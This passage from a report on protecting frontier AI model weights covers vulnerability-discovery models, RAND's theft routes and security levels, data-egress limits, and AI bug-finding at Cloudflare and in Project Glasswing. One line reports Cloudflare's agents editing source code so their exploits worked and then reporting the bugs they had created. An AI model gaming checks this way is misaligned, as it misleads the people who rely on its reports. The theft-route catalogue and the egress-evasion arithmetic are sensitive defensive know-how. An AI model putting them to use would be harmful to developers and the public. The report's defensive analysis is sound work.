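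Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. If both find the same one, it is no use to the attacker, because the defender will fix it. The attacker gets a zero-day only when he finds something that the defender has missed. The defender misses a share (N − D) / N of the vulnerabilities, so the number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

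A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can be larger than N. Take a program with 10 vulnerabilities and two sides that make equal efforts. If each finds one, there is a 90 per cent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's, so the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the defender has missed half of them, and the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the attacker is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten he has none.

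| Vulnerabilities each side finds, out of 10 | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance that he has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search little, they seldom find the same vulnerabilities, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more to use. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that further searching leaves the attacker fewer and fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to fill them. They doubt that the pattern holds for missile defence, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship probably can't fire enough of them to stop every missile.

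Garfinkel and Dafoe count zero-days, but a thief who wants model weights may need only one. The last column of the table, which follows from the same assumptions, gives the thief's chance of having at least one. That chance is as high when each side has found nine vulnerabilities as when each has found one, and it reaches zero only when the defender finds the tenth. The advantage may therefore shift to the defender very late for this kind of theft, though it shifts sooner if the thief needs several zero-days to get through several barriers.

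The model also assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. Searches with the same AI will probably overlap, which Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate would favour the defender. Rescorla treats overlap as bad news. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, he had argued in 2005 that defenders gained little by looking for flaws, because attackers were unlikely to rediscover what defenders found. The two views of overlap differ because the model treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, while Rescorla has in mind the period before the patch is in place, when both sides know about the flaw and the attacker can use it. Overlap therefore helps defenders who patch quickly much more than those who patch slowly.

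Newer models take the delay into account. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repair as a queue. If a company's AI finds 50 flaws a week and its engineers can fix 30, the backlog grows by 20 a week, and an AI that finds more flaws makes it grow faster. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an example in which both sides double their capabilities. At the start, the attackers' net growth rate is 0.15, lower than the rates at which the defender discovers flaws (0.25) and patches them (0.20), and the expected total number of exploits is 34. After the doubling, the defender's rates rise to 0.50 for discovery and 1.20 for patching, but the attackers' net growth rate rises to 0.55. Because this exceeds the defender's discovery rate, the expected total has no limit. The figures are illustrative, and others would give a different result, but they show that equal progress on both sides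 can make a defender much worse off.

### An AI developer as the target

Most of these arguments concern software in general. Slayton (2017) argued in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that attack and defence both become easier for an organisation as it gets better at managing complex technology. She wrote in a summary for Harvard's Belfer Center that it makes sense to speak of a balance between offence and defence only for specific operations between specific adversaries. An AI developer has much in common with what Murphy and Stone call leading-edge organisations, which take the risk of attack seriously and have the money and skill to change their defences quickly. Murphy and Stone's gravest warnings are for trailing-edge organisations, which run old software with too few security staff. But leading-edge companies still get hacked. Attackers affiliated with the Chinese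 government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and US government reviewers partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture.

A rich developer gains most by shortening the delay in patching, because it can repair its own programs at once. Google has observed, according to Help Net Security, that cloud providers often repair flaws that AI finds in their own programs this way, without requesting an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. Old systems should also be less of a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are too young to have decades-old programs of their own.

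Rescorla's remarks on Firefox support the same conclusion. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, but he considers this a poor guide to how other software will fare, because Mozilla had early access to the model. AI developers always have early access to their own models, so Firefox is a fairly good guide for them, as long as thieves can't get an equally good model from someone else.

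Being able to tolerate failure helps a weight thief less than it helps an ordinary criminal. Only a handful of companies have frontier weights, so the thief can't spread attempts over thousands of targets, and each failed attempt may warn the company. But the small number of targets also removes a protection that other companies have. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) notes that an exploit may not be worth pursuing if the defender is likely to find the flaw first or repair it soon after a break-in. An ordinary criminal facing such a defender can rob someone else, but a state that wants a frontier model has few other targets, and the model would be worth a great deal of wasted effort.

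A developer still has to close every route, even if it searches much faster than the thief. *Defensive Sufficiency* treats the search for a flaw as a race in which each side finds the flaw at a random time. If the developer's AI takes a month on average to find any given flaw and the thief's takes a year, the thief will find it first one time in 13. If the software has 20 such flaws and the races are independent, the thief has about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of them first.

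What the attacker can do with that flaw depends on how soon the developer notices him. Copying two terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly four and a half hours, so a developer that cuts him off within an hour loses only part of the file.

Attackers can also exploit software that the AI developer did not write. Help Net Security counts 212 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026 in programs for running AI models, such as vLLM and Ollama. Nearly a quarter of them came from types of weakness that can let an attacker extract model files, among other things. Thieves as well as developers can search the public code of such programs, and a thief may find a flaw first.

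The developer's own software also changes often. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most of their vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear. Murphy and Stone mention new features, changes by suppliers and new employees as sources of new weaknesses, and note that even repairs can introduce flaws. A developer that rebuilds much of its software for every new generation of model may keep returning to the middle of the table, where the attacker does best.

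## The view that software vulnerabilities are not the main weakness

Most of the arguments so far, on both sides, concern who finds or fixes software flaws first. Some security experts think this contest matters less than it seems, because a thief can often reach the weights without exploiting a software flaw. Even if a developer's AI found every vulnerability in the company's software and its engineers patched them all the same day, someone could still bribe or threaten an engineer who loads the weights for her work. Another employee may have copied the weights to a spare server and forgotten about them, and a night cleaner could plug a device into an unattended computer.

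RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that when an attacker keeps trying, "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and which bug the attacker uses is a minor matter. The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach, from a login page to an employee's phone. On this view, a company should reduce what attackers can reach before it addresses flaws in what remains.

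### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 catalogue lists 38 routes someone could take to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. It includes most of them because thieves or spies have used them in real attacks, and a few, mostly specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge. The table below sorts the routes by whether an AI that scans software and its settings for vulnerabilities would reduce the risk from each. The categories are RAND's, but the division into columns is this report's rough judgement.

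| Category | Scanning reduces directly | Scanning reduces partly | Scanning does not reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws left unpatched; reported flaws without a full patch; single zero-days; zero-days in bulk | – | – |
| Stolen credentials | – | Passwords and keys left exposed; widening a first foothold | Tricking staff; guessing passwords |
| Broken access controls | Flaws in the access-control software | Weak encryption; planted backdoors | Secret keys stolen from other companies |
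| Going around the controls | Wrong settings | Weaker alternative logins | Forgotten or poorly guarded copies |
| Attacks specific to AI | Flaws in machine-learning software | Tampered machine-learning software or chips; prompts that make a model run code | Working out weights from a model's answers; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | – | Crossing into isolated networks | Signals leaking from equipment; wiretaps |
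| Physical access | – | Defeating digital locks and cameras | Reaching the machines; planted USB devices; devices in homes or hotels; breaking into protected chips; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | – | Compromised equipment and services; compromised outside code | Suppliers who hold the company's data |
| Human intelligence | – | – | Bribery and persuasion; extortion; spies who apply for jobs; pressure through investors or partners; access granted by the company's leaders |

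Scanning directly reduces seven routes, partly reduces eleven and does nothing about the other twenty. This count does not measure risk, since an email that tricks an employee and a military takeover count as one route each. But several of the routes scanning misses are common. In 2022, for example, an intruder got into Uber by tricking an employee into giving up a password and then into approving the login.

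A scanner is much better at finding wrong settings than forgotten copies of a model's weights. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and over 30,000 internal messages, because an access token covered more files than its creator intended. That is many times the size of a frontier model's weights, and a good scanner might have detected the token. A forgotten copy of the weights has no flaw for a scanner to find, because it is an ordinary file in the wrong place, perhaps a snapshot that an engineer saved during training and never deleted.

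Attackers can also get in through suppliers. The thieves who took financial data on 110 million customers of the American retailer Target got in through its heating and air conditioning contractor. A supplier's software may also contain a deliberately disguised backdoor, which is harder to spot than an accidental flaw. A scanner can check only the components it is given, and according to the summary of Nevo's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the owner of a computer system has never heard of around 98 per cent of its components.

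Physical attacks can be cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer cost $180 in 2024. Attackers posing as overnight janitors attached keystroke recorders to computers at a Japanese bank's London office, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

Recruiting an employee is also easier than people think, because recruiters can lie about who they work for. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks that her company should be more open, or that AI should advance more slowly. The recruiter tells her that copying a file would serve that cause. This should worry AI developers in particular, since their staff often hold strong views on both questions.

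The argument is even stronger for training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways they could leak, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these methods.

### Which attackers could use which routes

RAND estimated how likely each class of attacker is to succeed by each route. It asked its experts for scores, showed them the provisional results, collected corrections and then held workshops to debate them. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so the published scores are roughly the middle of expert opinion, not exact averages. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. An operation counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even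 if stealing them requires other attacks.

The classes differ mainly in people, time and money. At the bottom is one person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000. At the top are a thousand specialists who work for years with up to $1 billion. These are some of the scores:

| Route | Amateurs (up to $1,000) | Professionals (up to $10,000) | Criminal groups (up to $1 million) and insiders | States, standard operation (up to $10 million) | States, top priority (up to $1 billion) |
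|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in access-control software | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribery and persuasion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Spies who apply for jobs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Every class of attacker scores at least as well by tricking staff as by attacking the access-control software, and an amateur has about an even chance of succeeding that way. This is good evidence that bugs aren't the main weakness, but the scores assume an average technology company with only basic protection, such as passwords backed up by codes sent to a phone. Physical security keys, which RAND already expects at SL2, defeat most of the tricks that get past such codes, so an amateur would do much worse against a frontier developer that uses them.

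Only states can use some routes to stealing a model. RAND counts eight of these in its main text and about a dozen in a summary. One is planting a spy among job applicants, which a company that defends itself only against criminals may never have considered.

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but much less about physical attacks, suppliers and spies. So the view rests most heavily on the numbers they were least sure of. Those numbers could easily be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. The experts did generally agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

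### What the highest levels demand

At its upper security levels, RAND assumes that some attackers will get in and tries to make the weights hard to copy even for them. Starting at SL3, nobody may read the weights file directly, and staff work through programs that let them use the model without copying it. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data that code can send out. At most 50 may work with the weights freely in an isolated room, and 20 may make copies.

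At SL4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states, the weights stay on separate machines behind hardware that can pass on requests and answers but cannot run other programs. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines. Auditors have to examine the code inside every piece of hardware, including the AI chips, where RAND sees a particularly large gap. Any change to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can review it. The company also needs about 100 security staff and four layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the others fail.

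SL5 doubles the layers to eight. Except when serving customers, the company keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Armed guards protect the network, nobody works on it alone, and inspectors regularly check its devices for drill holes and swapped cables. All software comes from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community, and hardware from outside needs continuous vetting. To serve customers, the company would keep the weights in sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot release its weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device.

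These rules would slow research a great deal. Researchers could no longer load the weights and test an idea the same day. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give users the whole weights file, so they would break the rules even at SL3. Popular machine-learning platforms rely on so much outside code that they probably wouldn't pass a strict SL4 review, and the company would have to secure them at great effort or build its own. At SL5, engineers would not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a failed service. The rules would also slow safety research, which a careful developer is supposed to use its lead to do.

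The experts disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. SL4 also still requires security staff who can discover zero-days, and SL5 requires a team that does so full-time. An AI that finds vulnerabilities could do much of that work, but it would meet only a small part of either level's requirements.

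### How long a data limit delays a thief

Limits on outgoing data are the clearest example of a defence that works whether or not the software has flaws. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy two terabytes of weights in under five hours. At SL4, hardware such as a low-capacity cable limits how fast data can leave. RAND suggests a limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, but says the right figure needs more research. For two terabytes, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 274 megabytes a day, so copying all the weights would take 20 years.

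A thief might not need the whole file of weights. If the developer stores each weight as a 16-bit number, the thief can round it to 4 bits, and the model will still work decently. Many frontier models also have parts that they use only for some questions, and RAND thinks even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities.

| What the thief copies | Size | Days at 274 megabytes a day |
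|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2,000 gigabytes | 7,300 |
| All the weights, rounded to 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 1,825 |
| A quarter of the weights, rounded to 4 bits | 125 gigabytes | 456 |

For this reason RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. Fifteen months is still long enough for the developer to notice the theft and for the model to lose much of its value to a rival. The limit also has to cover all copies together. If a company kept ten copies, each with its own limit, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the useful part from each and finish in 46 days.

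The limit slows a thief who has a zero-day just as much as one who has a stolen password or a bribed researcher. It doesn't stop somebody from walking out with a hard drive, so the guards and the ban on phones are also needed. At SL5, people may carry up to 50 gigabytes a month out of the isolated network, once several reviewers have approved each item. The smallest version in the table would fit into two and a half months of that allowance, so protecting the weights depends on careful review. One expert also told RAND that classified networks meant to have no link to the internet made unintended contact with it about 300 times a year.

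Serving customers also requires sending data out. In plain text, 274 megabytes is roughly 130,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and a popular chatbot gives far more than that in a day. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them incredibly useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use. Both sides may be partly right, because a limit that would cripple a public service could be tolerable on a network used only for research.

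### The argument that companies are not on track

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey argued that developers would not reach SL5, the top security level, without the state's help. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI. He thought developers needed SL5 because the most capable states would surely make leading AI companies a priority, and he guessed that most were then between SL2 and SL3.

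His examples show how little a thief may need. Lapsus$, a hacking group he describes, with slight exaggeration, as a bunch of teenagers, stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chip maker Nvidia. It got in by deceiving people and used no zero-days. The US government had strong reasons to protect the plans for its F-35 fighter, but Chinese hackers obtained many of them, partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on the plane and moving from there to others.

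Jeffrey said RAND had suggested that the research needed for SL5 might take up to five years. If developers had started on the day he spoke, they would have finished in early 2029. He guessed that the whole effort would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't, so he expected too few companies to do it.

He wanted help from the state for several reasons beyond money. Companies normally test their defences by hiring people to attack them, but he thought state hackers were much better than the best private testers. They can also do things that would be illegal for a private firm, such as planting spies among the staff. Data centres need armed guards, and hiring laws limit how far a company can investigate applicants. But he did not want the government to take over. Its agencies have suffered serious breaches, it struggles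 to pay top engineers, and he feared giving it a monopoly on such a powerful technology. He proposed a partnership instead, but admitted he had no clear plan for one.

Jeffrey's figures are uncertain. He said that he could not judge the five-year estimate himself and hoped it was wrong, and that his cost estimate was not well calibrated. RAND's final study says only that some of the measures may take years. Jeffrey's argument about incentives is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It is also consistent with Karnofsky's later conclusion that Anthropic could not protect its models against state-backed theft in time without something close to a pause. Still, Jeffrey called the security problem one of the most tractable in AI safety, because most of the necessary techniques already exist and the rest need engineering more than new science.

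### What AI can do besides finding bugs

The hopeful side can reply that AI is useful for much more than finding bugs. Jeffrey himself thought using AI for defence would be very important and might give defenders an advantage, though he did not say how. Shlegeris's four practices, such as reviewing every command that staff type, are mostly aimed at people who misuse their access. An AI can also review a network's design, every account's permissions and the software that suppliers send.

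This wider use of AI would help with perhaps nine of the twenty routes that scanning does not address. An AI could search every disk each week for large files that look like weights, which would find most of the forgotten copies. It could reject weak passwords, flag emails that ask employees to approve a login, and reduce what each supplier can see. It could also look for customers whose requests resemble an attempt to distil the model or work out its weights. The email and customer checks are weaker defences, because attackers can use AI to write more convincing emails and can spread their requests over many accounts.

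An AI can't prevent bribery, extortion or the hiring of a spy, but it can make each of them less useful. If no employee can copy the weights alone, a briber has to recruit two or three people without any of them reporting him. An AI that reads access records may also notice when somebody opens files unrelated to their job. In almost 40 per cent of the convictions covered by a US Defense Department study cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Catching more of these cases would require a good deal of surveillance, and some of the company's best people might leave.

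The wider use of AI might also reduce the time and money needed to reach the highest levels. Much of the work SL4 requires is slow and needs experts, such as auditing the code inside hardware or replacing a machine-learning platform with a smaller one that relies on less outside code. If an AI did most of this, a developer might need less than five years and less than a third of its budget. The developer would still have to build the sealed devices and find chips it can trust, and an AI cannot tell from a chip's design whether the factory followed it.

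AI reviewers do little to block the remaining eleven routes. Six are physical, and two involve picking up signals or tapping wires. A developer needs guards, shielded rooms and probably government help to defend against these eight. Another is the theft of secret keys from other companies, which only those companies can prevent. The last two involve the developer's own investors, partners and leaders. If the leaders agree to give someone access to the weights, an AI that manages permissions will carry out their decision.

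## Can AI find and fix the vulnerabilities that matter?

When a theft depends on a software flaw, AI can prevent the theft only if it finds the flaw first and somebody then repairs it properly. AI has become much better at finding flaws, but repairing them has turned out to be slower. On CyberGym, an academic test built from known vulnerabilities, language models found under 20 per cent at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

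### From source code to patch

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) is the most detailed published account of a company using AI to search its own code for flaws. Its engineers couldn't simply ask a model to search a large program, because after about an hour the model reached the limit on how much text it could work with at once and lost bugs it had found earlier. A single run also found only about half of the bugs that several runs would find, and mostly the simpler ones. So the engineers built a harness, a program around the model that gives it code, runs its tests and checks its findings. They began with about 450 lines of instructions, and six weeks later the harness covered 128 repositories, each holding the code of one program or component.

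The harness first splits the work into tasks. Three agents, which are copies of the model that can use tools, read the code and describe how the program is built and where an outsider could reach it. They also choose which kinds of attack to try, either from about ten built-in kinds or by inventing others to suit the program. Each combination of a part of the code and a kind of attack becomes a separate task. In the earlier example of a program that sends text back to its sender, one task might be to look for memory errors in the part that reads messages.

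Another agent, called a hunter, takes each task and tries to break the code. It can compile pieces of the program and run them in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a crash does no harm. Giving hunters a sandbox improved their results more than any other change. In the example, the hunter might send a one-word message with a false length and check the reply. Before it can report a flaw, it has to state who the attacker would be and what the flaw would let them do that they couldn't already do. This rules out empty findings, such as a report that someone with permission to write to a database can change its contents.

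Cloudflare requires every report to include a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original program. It introduced this rule because agents sometimes edited the source code to make their exploit work and then reported the bug they had created. A non-AI program checks that the files named in the report exist. A separate agent, which can't report flaws of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. The agent that reported the flaw has no say in the verdict.

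The findings that survive go to a second system running on a different model. It merges duplicates and checks configuration and deployment records to see whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the running service, which determines how urgent the flaw is. A last agent prepares the patch and runs the test before and after applying it. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. If it still fails, or if other tests start failing, the system blocks the patch. An engineer reviews every patch before it is merged because, in Cloudflare's experience, a model that can patch freely will fix a security bug while quietly breaking something unrelated.

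By June 2026 the hunters had produced 20,799 suspected flaws, of which about 12,057 remained after attempts to disprove them. Another scanner brought the total to 13,841. The second system removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or belonged to a different repository, leaving 7,245 for engineers to handle. Cloudflare says the results came from an isolated research experiment and does not say how many flaws it had fixed.

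By one estimate, an AI system finds about 80 distinct bugs in a typical repository of 30,000 lines and drafts patches for all of them in roughly 14 hours. About ten of the bugs are urgent, and engineers review and deploy the patches for those within five days. The other patches take 15 to 20 days, because installing all 80 at once would risk breaking the service.

Cloudflare's experience is probably the best available guide to what an AI developer could do, because the company was searching its own code with its own records at hand and did not have to wait for anyone else to accept a patch. But the results fall short of the hopeful view. A full scan of a complex repository takes hours, so Cloudflare runs them periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper harnesses for checking each code change. The patch-writing agent is still the newest and slowest part of the system.

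### Why a repair is harder to check than a flaw

One example is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but a repair has to work for every possible input. Suppose an AI repairs the text-returning program by making it reject any message with a stated length over 1,000 characters. The original exploit used a stated length of 10,000, so it now fails and the test passes. But an attacker can still send one word, claim that it is 900 characters long and get back a piece of the server's memory. Honest customers whose messages are over 1,000 characters now get an error. A second test would have caught either mistake, but somebody would have had to think of it. This is probably why some of the repairs Heldt and colleagues tested stopped the original exploit but not other exploits.

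Flaws are harder to confirm when they don't make a program crash or leak memory. A logic bug breaks a rule the program is supposed to follow, such as that only an administrator may delete accounts, and often nobody has written the rule down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs in four open-source projects. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them from the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule to check.

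A developer should benefit from this more than a thief, because it can tell its AI the rules for its own systems, such as that only the programs serving customers may load the weights, while an outsider's AI has to guess them. The advantage is probably smaller than the test suggests, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that each bug broke. A developer would have to write down hundreds of rules and could easily leave out the one that mattered.

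Using the same method, an AI found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks the chip's software before letting it start. The flaw could have let the chip run unverified software. RAND's highest security levels depend on hardware of this kind, so this flaw, at least, could matter a great deal to someone guarding model weights.

The usual baseline for automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched, without human help, open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four in five, and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Because the organisers knew what they had planted,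 repairs to those flaws were easier to judge than repairs to unfamiliar ones.

By 2026 companies were using AI to patch their own programs. Anthropic said in a progress report, *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), that customers of its Claude Security product had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these were or whether anyone later tried to get past the patches. It attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

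### Project Glasswing

Those volunteers had a much harder time with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort since April 2026 to find flaws in important software using AI. It began with about 50 partner organisations that could use Claude Mythos Preview before the public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

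Within about a month, the first partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and most of the flaws were still secret when Anthropic published the totals.

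Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 per cent) deserved a high or critical rating. If the same share of the rest deserved that rating, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

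That estimate would be too high if the checkers had started with the most convincing reports. But the share of real flaws did not fall as they worked through more of the list, which is somewhat reassuring. By 2 November the model had produced 37,966 suspected flaws of all severities, and reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had checked, or 94.2 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

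Far fewer flaws had been repaired. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical vulnerabilities to the people who maintain the software, who had patched 75. It held another 827 that it had confirmed but not yet reported, which is exactly the kind of list an intruder would like to steal. Other counts differ because they cover different dates, severities and software:

| Date | What the count covers | Vulnerabilities | Patched |
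|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | Open source, high or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| 22 May 2026 | Open source, all severities, reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic's public ledger, all severities | 7,349 | 217 |
| Published 30 November 2026 | Open source, all severities, in 680 projects | 5,087 | 629 |
| Published October 2026 | Survey of 33 organisations, plus Anthropic's own scans | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 |

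The second row is from Anthropic's online dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The ledger figures are from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the later count of 629 is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The ledger probably misses many repairs. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, had itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marked as fixed.

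The survey figures are the largest and the hardest to check. The partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's scans added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 had high or critical ratings. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only some of the partners answered. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports 9,300 patches. A patch sometimes fixes several flaws, so these may have fixed more than 7 per cent of the flaws.

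Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the findings but thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but it means outsiders have to take most of the large numbers on trust.

Maintainers who have seen individual reports give mixed accounts. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports had been appalling about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was less impressed. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, he had received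 45 reports. Of the 34 he had looked at, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were awaiting a decision.

His results differ sharply from those in a test of Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that sends maintainers the AI's reports without human review. Outside testers examined 97 reports of high or critical flaws from an early version, covering 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, found that 11 described real flaws but were duplicates, and rejected one. Curl is only one project, and years of scrutiny may have left few serious flaws in it. The testers and the maintainer may also have used different standards. A maintainer knows which misuse the program was never meant to withstand, and Anthropic admits that its reports can be wrong about this or overstate a flaw's severity.

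VulnCheck also says that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities whose discovery it traced to Anthropic. This is some evidence that most of the findings are of little practical use to criminals, but weaker evidence that they would be of little use to someone trying to steal model weights. Anthropic reports flaws privately, so attackers may not have known about many of them until a patch came out. A state with a good zero-day would also try hard to hide its use.

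Repairs are slow mainly because people have to do them. High and critical bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic also fell behind on checking, and by October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Its OSS Scanner avoids that delay by leaving the checking to maintainers who volunteer for it.

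An AI developer doesn't have to wait for outside maintainers when it fixes its own programs. It can also patch its own copy of Linux, though it must then maintain the altered version until the official patch arrives. But its engineers still have to check the findings, and a company racing its competitors may set aside no more of their time for this than a group of volunteers would.

### The model and the harness

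A developer starts with a large advantage over a thief if finding flaws depends mostly on having the newest model, but a much smaller one if an older model in a good harness does nearly as well. Niels Provos, a security researcher who has worked at Google and Stripe, argues that the harness matters more in an August 2026 article for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

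Anthropic had publicised Mythos Preview with a 27-year-old flaw that the model had found in the operating system OpenBSD. Provos, who had added the faulty code himself in November 1998, tried to find the flaw again with his own harness and cheaper public models. His first attempt, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it. He then guided Claude Opus 4.6 through writing a small program that tried many inputs. The flaw appeared only when the difference between two numbers was one of two values out of 4.3 billion, and the program found them within seconds.

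Provos had told the models where to look, so this is only weak evidence of how they would do on an unfamiliar program. His later results are more persuasive. With Opus 4.6, the harness found a new vulnerability in widely used media software. He then ran the same harness with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and it found a flaw that had been in another important library for eighteen years. An investigation cost about $150 with Opus and about $30 with Sonnet or GLM 5.1. Provos is withholding the names of the affected programs while maintainers fix them, so others can't yet check these claims.

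He concedes that the model matters too. A smaller model he tried could not run his harness, and he used the stronger Opus 4.7 to work out how dangerous the eighteen-year-old flaw was.

Anthropic's test on 21 logic bugs gives better evidence about models because the researchers changed only the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models' training data may have included descriptions of some of the bugs. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten oldest. The newer models still did better on the nine bugs that were unfamiliar to every model, though that is a small sample. Sonnet 4.5 found none of them, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

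The same experiment also shows that the method matters a lot, even with the best model available. Without being told the rules, Mythos 5 found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and eight by reasoning informally about whether it was correct. It found none when combined with fuzzing, a traditional technique that feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs. It also found none with symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs would lead a program down each possible path.

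Cloudflare recommends switching between models and using one to check another's work, because different models find different shares of the bugs in the same program. It also gave its bug hunters a traditional tool for scanning source code, but they didn't use it at all in a month.

A good model doesn't fully make up for a bad harness, nor a good harness for a bad model. Even if a developer restricts access to its newest model, a thief can already find some serious flaws with an open-weight model and a good harness. But the developer can use its newest model in an equally good harness to look for flaws that the thief's older model would miss.

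### Whether vulnerabilities run out

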